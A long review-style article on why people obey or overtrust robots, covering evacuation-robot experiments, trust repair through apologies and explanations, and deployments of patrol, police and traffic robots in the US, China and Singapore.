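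The file-renaming task differed in another way that could have weakened the robot's authority. The Manitoba researchers had promised participants that they could leave at any time, and many participants raised this when they argued with the robot. Participants might think a man in a lab coat was entitled to change the terms of his own study, but if a robot that the engineering department was still testing contradicted the researchers, they could reasonably conclude that it had malfunctioned. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would matter in a building where a robot's orders conflicted with a loudspeaker announcement or with what staff had said during a drill.

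### Whether people obeyed the robot or the university

In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), Chang, Rea and colleagues argue that the robots in these experiments got their authority from humans, because a researcher had introduced each one as an experimenter or coach. They also discuss an android built to look like a famous professor. It got people to do questionable things, such as shredding documents, but only if they knew of the professor's achievements and found the robot credible.

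A robot has borrowed institutional authority when people believe that an organisation they recognise has put it in charge. The robot outside the Harvard residence got some of this authority from a made-up delivery company. Cormier's team also saw signs of it, reporting that participants may have come to see a person, rather than the robot, as the authority.

The university's authority cannot be the whole explanation, because the university backed both the actor in the lab coat and the Nao, yet far more people obeyed the actor. This is evidence that a human adds something, but the robot may still have contributed nothing. To find out, researchers would need a group that received the same prompts as text on a screen. The talking server comes closest to such a comparison, and it did no worse than the Nao. Geiskkovitch's team also compared a robot that seemed to act on its own with one that a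 person controlled. If people were obeying the person controlling the robot, they should have obeyed the second robot more, but the team found no difference, again with few participants.

Chang and colleagues tried to create authority through a robot's behaviour alone. They showed 942 people in Taiwan videos of Pepper guiding a visitor around a museum. In one version, the robot gave short, prompt answers and moved steadily. In the other, it chatted freely, paused for varying lengths of time, moved unevenly and commented on things that happened behind it. The researchers hoped the second version would make the robot seem highly capable or controlled by a hidden human. Viewers then said whether they would agree to four requests, such as filling in a questionnaire or donating 1,000 yen to robot research.

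People who watched the livelier robot agreed to slightly more requests on average than other viewers (3.53 versus 3.42, p = 0.047), although they sensed less authority (p = 0.022). Some thought the robot's authority came from the museum. Most said they had the right to decide for themselves, and that they agreed because the requests were reasonable and easy. Agreeing took only a click and a 30-second video, so the experiment provides little evidence about orders that people dislike. It does suggest that a robot can gain cooperation by talking well without seeming more authoritative.

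A robot whose authority has to come from someone else is not necessarily a poor warden. A human warden's authority also comes from someone else, either an employer or the fire service, and people accept it because they have met the warden, recognise the vest or expect colleagues to back up the order. Nothing in the evidence suggests that a robot's body could replace that backing.

### When a robot punishes people

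Wagner and Jois observe in *Castigation by Robot* (2019) that positions of authority often require the power to penalise people who disobey, so a robot in such a position might need that power too. They later tested how people react when a robot has it.

In *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, Jois and Wagner (2021) gave 40 people two two-minute rounds to sort coloured chips into five containers. Successfully sorting 40 chips earned a $3 bonus. The task was deliberately confusing, because each label named one colour in letters of another, and the rule about which colour to follow changed without warning. Participants wore an exoskeleton, a plywood frame strapped to the shoulders and arms, with joints that small motors could lock.

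After a mistake or a period of slow work, a recorded voice told the participant to stop for ten seconds as a punishment. In one of the two rounds, the frame also locked their arms. The researchers had explained all this beforehand, without deceiving anyone. They told half of the participants that the robot would decide when to punish them, and the other half that the experimenter would. The experimenter sat in the same place in both conditions and could press the button only when the software had detected a fault. The robot's body, the rules and the restraint were the same for both groups, but the groups differed in who seemed to be punishing them and whether the recorded voice was human or synthetic.

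Participants complied with every punishment in 30 of 40 rounds under the human and 21 of 40 under the robot (p = 0.036). The researchers had not expected anyone to disobey and had not planned this analysis. The analysis also counts each person twice, although most people behaved the same way in both rounds (21 complied in both and 10 in neither). A rough correction for this raises the p-value to about 0.09.

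Another problem is that people made about two more mistakes per round when the robot was punishing them. They therefore received more punishments, and ignoring just one made the round count as non-compliant. People who kept sorting during a punishment may also have made more mistakes as a result. The experiment gives reason to suspect that people accept punishment less readily from a robot, but it needs repeating with more people and a count of the punishments obeyed, which no one appears to have done.

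Some participants said they kept going because they wanted the bonus, and several took the spoken punishment as only a warning. If a $3 bonus can lead people to disobey a robot, a missing child certainly can. An evacuation robot also has no useful penalty to threaten. It can't fine people in a smoky corridor, and holding someone back by force could trap them. Jois and Wagner expect situations in which a robot may punish a person to be rare.

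### Informing, urging or commanding

A robot at the smoky junction could inform the visitor that there is a fire at the main entrance. It could urge the visitor to come this way, and ask again if they hesitated. Or it could command the visitor to leave by the left-hand corridor. These messages may differ by only a few words, but each works for a different reason.

Informing visitors works if they believe the robot knows where the fire is. They can also compare the message with the smoke they see, so informing is the safest approach when the robot might be wrong. However, people often delay even when they know there is a fire.

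Urging depends on attention and persistence, and on the robot seeming to be on the visitor's side. It suits people who have understood the message but have not moved. A shepherding robot can do this well because it can come back for anyone who hesitates. But repeating an instruction does not make it more likely to be right, and a faulty robot can repeat itself as easily as a working one. About half of the participants in the Manitoba study gave in to repeated prompts even though they were free to leave.

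Giving orders works only if people accept that the robot has a right to give them, and it can backfire. In a 2021 experiment at the University of Toronto, the robot Pepper tried to persuade 32 people to change their answers in tests of attention and memory. It either ran the session and controlled financial rewards and penalties, or acted as a helpful peer. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* reports that people generally listened to it less when it was in charge. In that role it persuaded only about 25% of men and 45% of women, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, though in such a small study the difference between men and women could easily be chance.

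Shane Saunderson, one of the researchers in the Pepper study, suggested that people may not see a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by it. Staff may avoid both problems in a fire if they have already introduced the robot as part of the evacuation plan. Nobody had given Pepper similar authority in the study, and only a little money was at stake.

In most buildings, the robot should first inform people, then urge those who don't move, giving the reason each time, as in "Fire at the main entrance. Use the back stairs." The reason takes a second or two to say, and it gives visitors grounds to reconsider if they find smoke on the back stairs. Managers should reserve commands for when they have reliable information and a mistaken order would do little harm, such as telling people not to enter a lift. They should also announce the robot's role in drills and have staff repeat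 its instructions, so that the robot never appears to overrule the people who put it there.

If someone still refuses, the robot should call a human warden and keep directing everyone else. Humans were obeyed at least as much as robots in all the obedience experiments that compared the two, and a warden can find out why the person won't leave.

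## Keeping people from relying on a robot too much

Trusting a robot too much is harder to notice than refusing to leave a building, because people who follow a faulty robot look just like people who follow a working one until they reach the smoke. After the smoke experiment, Wagner said in a Georgia Tech Research Institute account that the more important question might now be how to stop people from trusting such robots too much. Researchers have studied robots that explain their directions, apologise for mistakes, admit uncertainty or refuse to help.

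To judge these remedies, a designer needs to know what share of people follow the robot when its direction is right and what share follow when it is wrong. A remedy calibrates trust if it lowers the second share without lowering the first. An apology that raises both shares from 30% to 60% only makes the robot more persuasive. If the robot is right 19 times out of 20, most of the extra followers will reach safety, but when it is wrong, twice as many people as before will walk into danger.

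Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust repair from trust dampening in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. Repair restores trust after an error, while dampening holds trust down by showing a robot's limits. Most experiments have tested repair.

### How trust outgrows the evidence

In 2021, Ullrich and colleagues simulated how overtrust develops by asking 110 people to imagine leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot during a 28-day safari. Each day, participants chose between an entertaining jungle trip and a boring drive to a village where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat, and call for help if it hadn't. The robot worked for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

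Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three, then fell to 3.4 after the failures. Participants checked 3.2 times in the first week but 2.3 times in the third. Checking every second day would have saved the cat, but 58% of participants lost it.

Participants found out whether the robot had worked only if they checked that day, so by the end of the third week the average participant had seen about eight successful feedings. A robot that failed one day in ten would pass eight checks in a row 43% of the time. People in an office building who had seen an evacuation robot succeed in two or three drills would have even less evidence that it was reliable.

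Warning people in advance had little lasting effect on their trust. Participants who first watched a video of the robot preparing the food badly started with a trust score of 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who saw it succeed, but after a week the gap was less than a point. Of those who had seen the robot fail, 52% lost the cat, compared with 64% of the others. This difference was not significant, and with about 55 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the warning prevented many losses or none. Bad customer reviews had no significant effect on losses either. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a real robot, but the results give managers a reason to remind people of a robot's limits regularly instead of relying on one induction talk.

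### Explaining the direction

If a robot gives a reason, such as "Fire at the main entrance", people can check it against what they see, which should help them judge how much to trust the robot. But so far, researchers have mainly tested whether explanations make people follow the robot.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) reused the situation from the 2019 comparison of shepherding and handoffs where a robot took a detour and a crowd then contradicted it. The researchers gave each of 240 people one of four messages and compared them with people from the earlier experiment who had received none.

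| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow, with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the messages about being an emergency robot and knowing the closest exit led significantly more people to follow the robot than no message did. With the empty reason, "because I am a robot", the share of people who followed was three percentage points higher than with the plain invitation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

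The researchers did not test whether explanations have the same effect when the robot is wrong. The robot made its mistake before the alarm, and during the emergency its exit was as good as the crowd's because both were equally far away. Its claim to know the closest exit was therefore not really true, yet it was the most persuasive message. Participants could not check the claim, and a faulty robot could make it too. Such an explanation would probably attract more followers whether the robot is right or wrong. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the group's physical tests, and no one appears to have since published an evacuation experiment that varies whether the robot's explanation is true.

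Explanations also take time. In a second experiment with 116 people, a five-sentence explanation persuaded 39% to follow and a one-sentence explanation persuaded 42%, but people given the longer one took 7.5 seconds longer to get out, a substantial delay when most people needed only about half a minute. However, the researchers' test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, not the 0.004 they report, so the delay is less certain than it looks.

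A talkative robot may also distract people from their surroundings. In *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) had students follow a delivery robot around a university library. At one stop, only half of them noticed an emergency exit just outside their field of view, and when the robot was more engaging, nobody noticed it. The groups were very small, but few of the volunteers in the smoke experiment noticed the exit sign either.

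A designer should therefore have the robot give short reasons that people can check, which rules out "I know the closest exit". Researchers could test whether checkable reasons help people match their trust to the robot's reliability by showing half of the participants something that contradicts the robot, then counting how many still follow it.

### Apologising and promising

A robot's apologies and promises are meant to reassure people that it will not repeat a mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested both in a simulated office, where people had 30 seconds to escape a fire. In the emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had earlier led them efficiently to a meeting room, compared with 24% if it had taken a detour.

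For other participants, the robot took the detour and then apologised or promised to do better, in a speech bubble above its body. This made no significant difference when the robot did it on arrival at the meeting room. But when it apologised or promised during the emergency, just as people were about to decide whether to follow it, the share who followed was about as large as for the efficient robot. The message "This exit is closer" also worked, although a marked exit was about equally close.

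The researchers suggest that a promise to be a better guide "this time" is more convincing than one about a "next time" that may never come. Their evidence on timing is firmer for promises than for apologies. Significantly more people followed the robot after a late promise than after an early one (p = 0.003), but the difference between late and early apologies was not significant (p = 0.089). Only 25 people in the analysis had seen the early promise and 34 the early apology, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from either.

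The researchers analyzed 319 of the 450 participants, excluding the 29% who failed to identify the robot's message afterwards. People in a real alarm would also miss messages, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

None of the messages contained evidence that the robot had improved. In this simulation the robot did lead people to an exit, so nobody was harmed by believing it, but a robot about to fail again could display the same promise. Apologies and promises like these raise people's trust without making it better match the robot's reliability.

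People were more inclined to trust a robot again if its apology came with visible improvements, according to research described in the review *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025). Evacuees will rarely see the robot try again during a fire, so building managers would have to demonstrate the improvement at the next drill.

Words also lose their effect when a robot keeps failing. The University of Michigan (2023) reported an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then tried to restore trust with an apology, denial, explanation or promise. Safety+Health's *'Three strikes'* reports that none of these worked after three mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, notes that promises are particularly risky because trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair. People do eventually stop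 believing an unreliable robot, but that may be too late in an evacuation, where the first mistake could be fatal.

### Looking and sounding sorry

A robot can also express regret with its face and voice. Naderi and colleagues tested this with 30 students and a four-legged robot fitted with an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task it fetched foam blocks for a wall, and in another it counted the bricks left in storage. The robot showed a happy face when it succeeded and a sad one when it failed, and after a failure it also apologised and asked for a second chance.

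In the fetching task, average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology. The share of lost trust that returned was therefore

(65.6 − 57.0) / (76.5 − 57.0) = 44%.

In the counting task, the share was 38%. Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered more than ratings of its competence. After the apology in the fetching task, warmth returned to the high 70s, while competence reached only the low 60s. Participants seem to have found the robot pleasant again while still doubting its reliability. That distinction is sensible, but their overall trust also rose, although the robot had done nothing to earn it. Every participant received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without it.

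A robot that shows regret can be harder to refuse. In a 2016 experiment at the University of Bristol, a humanoid assistant called BERT2 dropped an egg and showed regret. This made people less dissatisfied, but many then hesitated to say no to the robot, apparently because they expected it to show distress again. Robohub reports that one participant complained of emotional blackmail and another lied to the robot. In a fire, it would be dangerous to follow a robot just to avoid upsetting it.

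Newer work still focuses on regaining trust. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to compare joking apologies with ordinary ones. They expect humour to help after minor errors but to lose its advantage, or do harm, after serious ones.

### Showing uncertainty or failure

A robot that signalled when it was unsure could reduce following only when its direction was likely to be wrong. Whether people should act on the signal depends on how often it gives a false alarm. Suppose that a robot is right 95% of the time, and that its warning light comes on for 80% of its wrong directions and 10% of its right ones. When the light is on, the chance that the robot is right is

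(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 70%.

When the light is off, the robot's direction has about a 99% chance of being right. A visitor whose remembered route has an 80% chance of being safe, whether the light is on or off, should follow the robot only when the light is off. But if the light also came on for 20% of right directions, the robot would still be right 83% of the time when the light was on, and the visitor would do better to follow it even then.

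People may not act on signs of failure even when they notice them. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, invited 40 people to a house for lunch with a friend, but the friend was absent and the friend's robot was there instead. For some participants the robot worked properly. For others, it carried out their selections incorrectly and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The robot then asked participants to throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password that it supplied.

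Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy than the one without faults, but they complied with both robots' requests about equally often. According to Washburn and colleagues, 27 of the 40 participants poured juice into the plant. If 20 people met each version of the robot, even a split of 16 to 11 would not have been statistically significant, so the faults could have had a moderate effect that the experiment did not detect. Compliance did differ significantly by type of request, including whether its effects could be undone.

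In a second 2015 paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem and colleagues sorted participants' reasons for complying. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) said they had simply followed instructions, which the researchers classed as being on "autopilot". Eight (20%) mentioned being in an experiment, and six expressed regret. The researchers did not ask directly whether being in an experiment influenced anyone, so more people may have complied for that reason. A robot's faults do not solve the problem of overtrust if people rate the robot lower but still comply.

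Washburn and colleagues concluded from their library study that visible faults can deter people from obeying a robot, but the evidence is weak. All three people who saw the delivery robot nudge an emergency exit door thought it was malfunctioning, and none opened the door. However, nobody opened it when the robot simply stopped in front of it either, and participants were unsure what the robot was trying to do. Faults may matter more when they affect the decision at hand, as when the 2016 robot pointed people towards a dark room during the emergency.

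Acknowledging a failure can even increase trust. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. After a failure, the robot carried on regardless, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault. People rated it higher when it acknowledged the failure, even vaguely.

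Some of that extra trust may be warranted, because a robot that detects its own faults gives people a chance to correct them. But the vague message didn't identify which action to doubt. When the robot named a misplaced piece or a failed grip, it also tried to correct the mistake, so the words alone may not explain its higher ratings in those cases. Ratings fell less when the same fault recurred than when faults varied, possibly because people could learn what to expect.

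When an evacuation robot warns people not to rely on it, it should also tell them what to do instead, as in "My smoke sensor has failed. Follow the exit signs." As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an evacuation experiment in which a robot showed more confidence when it was right than when it was wrong.

### Refusing or stopping

A robot that detects a fault it can't fix could stop giving directions. This would calibrate trust if people then found their own way out, but they may wait for the robot instead. When Washburn and colleagues' robot stopped at the emergency exit, participants stood beside it for a minute until it turned back. Before a robot stops, it should therefore direct people to the exit signs, then turn off its arrow and lower its arms. Having staff announce that the robot is broken may not be enough, since nine out of ten volunteers in the smoke experiment followed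 a robot after an experimenter told them it was broken.

Refusing a person's request can reduce trust even when the robot is right to refuse. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was leading a bystander out of the building. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first.

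| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, but by the end it had almost fully recovered among players who had received the explanation, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.026). The explanation was true, so the extra trust was warranted, but the researchers did not test whether a false excuse would have restored trust as much. Players also had to use the robot for some fires, so the game can't show whether people who distrusted the robot would have stopped relying on it.

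Recovery took several more fires in a game that lasted about 20 minutes, and an evacuee has much less time. If a robot refuses to lead a visitor back to a missing child, the visitor may leave the robot at once. When it refuses, the robot should offer an alternative, such as calling a warden who can search for the child.

### Recognising overtrust from behaviour

A robot could choose between these responses more carefully if it could detect when someone was trusting it too much. Penn State's *CAREER* describes a project on preventing overtrust in evacuations. The US National Science Foundation is funding it with $500,000 from June 2021 to May 2027. The project aims to find out which situations, past experiences and features of robots lead people to trust them too much, develop ways for a robot to recognise overtrust as it happens, and design commands and explanations that help people calibrate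 their trust. Wagner, who received the award, told Penn State that people naturally see automated machines as more knowledgeable and less prone to error than they are.

Warranted and unwarranted reliance can look alike, so a robot would have to both observe the person and estimate its own reliability. Someone who looks at exit signs and slows down at junctions is probably still checking the route, while someone who walks close behind the robot without looking around may not be. The lack of checking would matter most if the robot had just lost contact with the building's smoke detectors.

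Researchers have built some tools for studying these signs. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, developed a virtual-reality system that measures how far people stay from a robot and how they look for information. *Near Real-Time Position Tracking for Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023) deals with locating evacuees quickly enough for a robot to respond. The movement model by Nayyar and colleagues predicts where a follower will go next, but not whether that person trusts the robot too much. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test in which a robot recognised overtrust from an evacuee's behaviour and corrected it.

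Personality differences could also mislead such a system. In 2018, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues found in *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* that conscientious and agreeable people were more inclined to trust a robot in an emergency scenario. A detector trained on how readily people follow a robot might therefore pick out agreeable people instead of those who are overlooking a danger. Researchers would need to train it on recordings of people with a robot that was sometimes wrong during the emergency, but the evacuees in the Penn State movement recordings were following a robot to a real exit.

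## Using robots for patrol and traffic policing

Robots already patrol car parks and direct traffic, but mostly without the comparisons an experiment provides. Two researchers at the University of Technology Sydney came closer to a controlled test with ordinary passers-by.

### A robot guard at a closed exit

In *Robot authority and human obedience*, Agrawal and Williams (2017) describe using a robot as a security guard in a building open to the public. On two Sunday afternoons, they placed a PR2, a research robot with two arms and a wheeled base, in front of one of the main exits. It obstructed the door and the button that opened it at weekends, but people could walk around the robot. Another exit was 30 metres away. When the robot detected a face, it kept looking at that person and said in a deep voice that this exit was closed and they should use the other one. Nobody controlled the robot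 remotely, though a researcher watched from out of sight for safety.

The researchers tried two versions of the guard. One held a small sign that read "The exit is Closed" and kept its arms still. The other had no sign, but if someone kept approaching, it spread its arms and raised its torso. It made these movements faster when the person approached faster.

| Version of the guard | Took the other exit | Average rating for aggression, from 1 to 5 |
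|---|---|---|
| Speech and a sign | 29 of 37 (78%) | 1.73 |
| Speech, arm and torso movements | 29 of 48 (60%) | 2.35 |

People found the gesturing robot significantly more aggressive (p = 0.006), but this did not make more of them obey. The 18-point difference in compliance could be due to chance (p = 0.10 on Fisher's exact test). If it is real, either the missing sign or the threatening arms might explain it, because the researchers changed both at once.

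*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites this experiment for a link between perceived human-likeness and compliance, but the evidence for that link is weak. Among the 43 people who met the gesturing robot and filled in the questionnaire, those who obeyed rated its human-likeness 2.74 out of 5 and those who disobeyed rated it 2.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). In addition, the robot spread its arms only at people who ignored its first instruction, so their ratings may reflect what it did after they disobeyed.

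Everyone met the same robot body, so even a large gap in ratings could not have shown whether designers should build a more human-like guard. The experiment also lacked a condition with only a notice on the door, which might have redirected just as many people. Its most useful result is that 58 of 85 passers-by used another exit because a robot they had never seen, and that no researcher had introduced, told them to. An evacuation robot would make a similar request, but here the detour was only 30 metres and nobody was in danger. No one appears to have repeated the experiment.

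### Why patrol programmes ended

Most commercial patrol robots in the United States don't look human. The best known is the K5, made by the Californian company Knightscope, which is cone-shaped, about the size of a person and covered in cameras. For 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published in August 2026, the nonprofit outlet Proof News contacted contract holders and searched news reports. It found at least 21 security-robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and the most cancellations.

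Some programmes were short trials that reached their end date, so the 13 robots should not all be counted as failures. The list also relies partly on news reports, so it may miss robots that work without publicity in private warehouses. The reasons operators gave are more informative than the total.

| Place | The robot's job | How it ended | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin, Ohio | Patrolling a parking garage | Returned in May 2026 | Did not fully meet operational needs |
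| Times Square subway station, New York | Patrolling overnight with a police officer | Trial expired in 2024 | None |
| San Antonio airport, Texas | Responding to door alarms | No lease after a one-month trial in 2024 | Trouble with navigation, badge scanning and communication |
| Salem, Oregon | Deterring trespassers in a parking garage | Trial ended in April 2026 | No more funding |
| Tempe, Arizona | Patrolling a mixed-use campus | Gone by March 2026 | None |

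Two of these operators said the robot did not do the job well enough, and one had run out of money. None blamed its looks or public objections.

The Dublin robot patrolled the Rock Cress parking garage from 25 July 2025 to 12 May 2026, according to Vugrincic (2026) in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*. The City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology* page also refers to the garage, but 404 Media places the robot in a downtown park. The city had paid for a second robot to patrol Riverside Crossing Park, but never deployed it. After an expected refund, the programme cost $67,548.

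In almost ten months, the Dublin robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. Kurt Knutsson, a technology columnist for Fox News, reports that the city collected no other measures of performance. Without them, the zeros are hard to interpret, because a robot that scared off every thief would have the same record as one in a garage that would have had no crime anyway. The city could have counted how often people pressed the robot's emergency button, or compared complaints with those at a similar garage. The city also added gate arms and mirrors to the garage during the trial, so even a clear fall in crime would have had several possible causes.

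In a trial in Salem, three robots made by the Oregon company Daxbot photographed vehicles that broke a garage's rules and shared data with the police. Complaints about the garage have been "drastically down" since the trial ended, but a police sergeant told Proof News that this could be due to traffic-calming devices or to lasting effects of the patrols.

Mayor Eric Adams argued for New York's subway trial on cost, saying that a K5 robot cost $9 an hour to lease, less than the minimum wage (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Makes Public Safety-Related Announcement*, 2023). The robot would work from midnight to 6 a.m., record video without facial recognition, and connect people to a live person when they pressed a button. But a police officer had to walk beside it throughout the two-month trial, so the city was paying for both. Officials said the officer was there mainly to answer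 questions from the public and that the robot would later patrol alone.

According to Knutsson, the robot still needed chaperones and could not use stairs. Its inability to use stairs limits where it can go in a subway station, but does not affect whether people obey it. Because the officer was present, the trial could not show whether people would obey the robot on its own.

The robots in Tempe, also from Daxbot, did give people orders. In a video that reached *America's Funniest Home Videos*, one with blue eyes told an onlooker to "leave the premises", but the onlooker outwitted it. Adam Pioth, who posted the video, told Proof News that he visited the robots often and that they later no longer shouted that he was trespassing, but would stop, look at him and move on slowly. A single video can't show how often people comply, especially since people quietly leaving would not have made an entertaining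 one. It does show that an order achieves little once people have learned that nothing happens if they ignore it.

People disagree about patrol robots partly because they expect different things from them. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that the robots' visible cameras can sometimes deter crime without the cost of a guard's salary, but he called the robots "more optics than results". Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, argued that they can't handle the ambiguous situations guards face every day. Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, said that people and technology work best together, and the company has bought a firm that employs human guards. If visible cameras are what deter people, a patrol robot's body matters mainly because it moves the cameras around and makes them easy to notice.

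### The New York police robot dog

Public objections, some of them about the robot's appearance, did end one programme. In December 2020, the New York Police Department acquired a Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics (University of Michigan STPP, 2024). Police nicknamed it Digidog and took it to an apparent hostage situation in the Bronx and later to a public housing building in Manhattan. Officials ended the lease, worth about $94,000, on 22 April 2021, four months early. They disclosed this in response to a subpoena from two City Council members for records about the robot, according to WGBH's *Creepy Robot Dog Loses Job With New York Police Department* (2021).

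Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* reports that some people thought the robot cost too much, others thought it threatened civil liberties, and many found it creepy. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York congresswoman, called such machines "surveillance ground drones" and objected that police were testing them on low-income communities of colour. In Connecticut Public (2021), she also asked when new technology for education, healthcare or housing had received the same priority in underserved communities. Making the robot look better would not have addressed either of her objections.

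A spokesperson for Bill de Blasio, then mayor, called the NYPD's Digidog robot "creepy, alienating", according to ABC7 New York's *NYPD's 'Digidog' returned, 'put down' after viral outrage*. Police officials replied that it kept officers out of harm's way and cost less than robots they already had. They blamed the outcry on "politics, bad information and cheap sound bites".

Police have a serious safety argument for using robots, because an officer faces less risk if a machine can look around a corner first. FOX 5 NY's *NYPD to dump robotic police dog following backlash* reports that the department had used robots in hostage and hazardous-material incidents for more than four decades. But the cameras that protect officers also record residents, so the safety argument doesn't resolve the question of surveillance. Gizmodo's *NYPD was forced to abandon 'digidog'* reports that the robotic dog's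 mere presence at the public housing building started a debate, although police said it played no active part there.

Two years later, in April 2023, Adams, who had succeeded de Blasio, announced that the police had bought two robot dogs of the same design. His press secretary said they cost about $738,000, paid for with forfeited money (City & State New York, 2023). Adams said that "a few loud people" had opposed the first robot. StateScoop reports that the police planned to use the new ones for bomb threats and hostage negotiations, and that the city's fire department had already used one successfully for a year.

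The robot still had four legs and no face, and the police had described similar uses for it in 2021. The biggest change was that the city had a new mayor. This suggests that a disturbing appearance can strengthen opposition to a robot without determining whether it stays in service.

Concerns about surveillance also continued after the argument about the robot's looks had ended. OIG-NYPD, the police department's inspector general, found that the police had included Digidog in their general policy for surveillance cameras instead of publishing a separate one, which limited what the public could learn about the robot. The inspector general's office told the City Council that the police should at least have updated that policy, because the dogs bought in 2023 had enhanced capabilities (citymeetings.nyc, *Findings on Digidog and Other Surveillance Technologies From 2023 Report*, 2025).

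### Traffic robots in police uniform

Chinese cities have gone much further in making robots look like police officers. On 1 May 2026, Hangzhou put 15 traffic robots to work at busy junctions. People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes them as 1.88 metres tall and modelled on the city's uniformed traffic police, with a black police cap and a reflective vest. They move on four wheels and use their arms to make eight standard traffic signals in time with the lights. They also give directions when asked and warn people who stop over the line or ride without a helmet.

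The robots can't make arrests. An official at their maker, SUPCON Information, said they run from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control and move between preset positions, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report. Traffic police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

Unlike the order in Tempe, a warning from one of these robots also has consequences. If someone ignores three reminders, the system sends a record of the violation to a police warning centre. People's Daily, a state newspaper, describes one rider who moved back behind the line as soon as the robot asked. The deputy head of the local traffic squadron was also working at the junction, so the rider may have been responding to the officer, the camera, the robot's uniform or the polite reminder itself. The rider could also see the line and already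 knew the rule, whereas an evacuee usually can't check where the fire is.

SUPCON says that the robots have helped to reduce monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify this, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its questions. The figure also lacks a comparison with junctions that had no robot. Suppose that violations fell by 40% where there were robots but by 25% at similar junctions without them. If the robot junctions would otherwise have followed the same trend, the reduction due to the robots would be

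1 − 0.60/0.75 = 20%,

which is half of the headline figure. If the city had picked junctions where violations were unusually high that month, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

People's Daily reported that the robots had issued more than 25,000 warnings by 26 June, or about 440 a day. By 20 August, the company's total was more than 170,000, which implies about 2,600 a day over the intervening eight weeks. A 40% fall in violations is hard to reconcile with a sixfold rise in daily warnings, unless the robots worked longer hours, detected more of the violations or counted warnings differently. The number of warnings also doesn't show how many people obeyed them.

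SUPCON also says its robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy. If that means 95 in every 100 warnings are correct, as many as 8,500 of the 170,000 warnings could have gone to people who had done nothing wrong. Riders who learn the robot is sometimes mistaken have good reason to check whether a warning is correct before they comply.

SUPCON told Reuters that nearly 50 such robots were working in about eight cities and that it expected almost 200 by the end of the year. On 3 October, a 1.73-metre robot called Xiao'an started directing traffic beside officers in Jingzhou, according to People's Daily Online's *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (2026). In the same month, DEEP Robotics tested its DR02, a two-legged humanoid, at junctions in Hangzhou. InternetUA's *Помічники поліції. У Китаї гуманоїдні роботи допомагають регулювати рух* (2026),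 a Ukrainian report, says that the robot reminds people of the rules by voice and gesture and issues no fines. The report gives no figures for how many people obeyed.

### Humanoids for work that people find dangerous

Sun (2026), in *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, reports that a new research centre in Singapore, backed by about S$100 million, will develop humanoid robots for the police, civil defence and prison services. Potential uses include handling hazardous materials, investigating the scene of an explosion, searching prison cells and restocking ambulances. None of these involves patrolling the streets or giving the public orders.

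The developers chose a human-like body because it can work in places built for people and use officers' existing tools, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечні завдання. Сингапур готує гуманоїдних роботів для роботи з вибухівкою* (2026). A robot that has to turn a valve or kneel to collect bomb fragments needs hands and legs whether or not anyone obeys it. Singapore has been testing Gibson, a robot on wheels, for airport patrols, according to *2025 a year of game changers and big wins* by HTX, the government agency that develops technology for these services.

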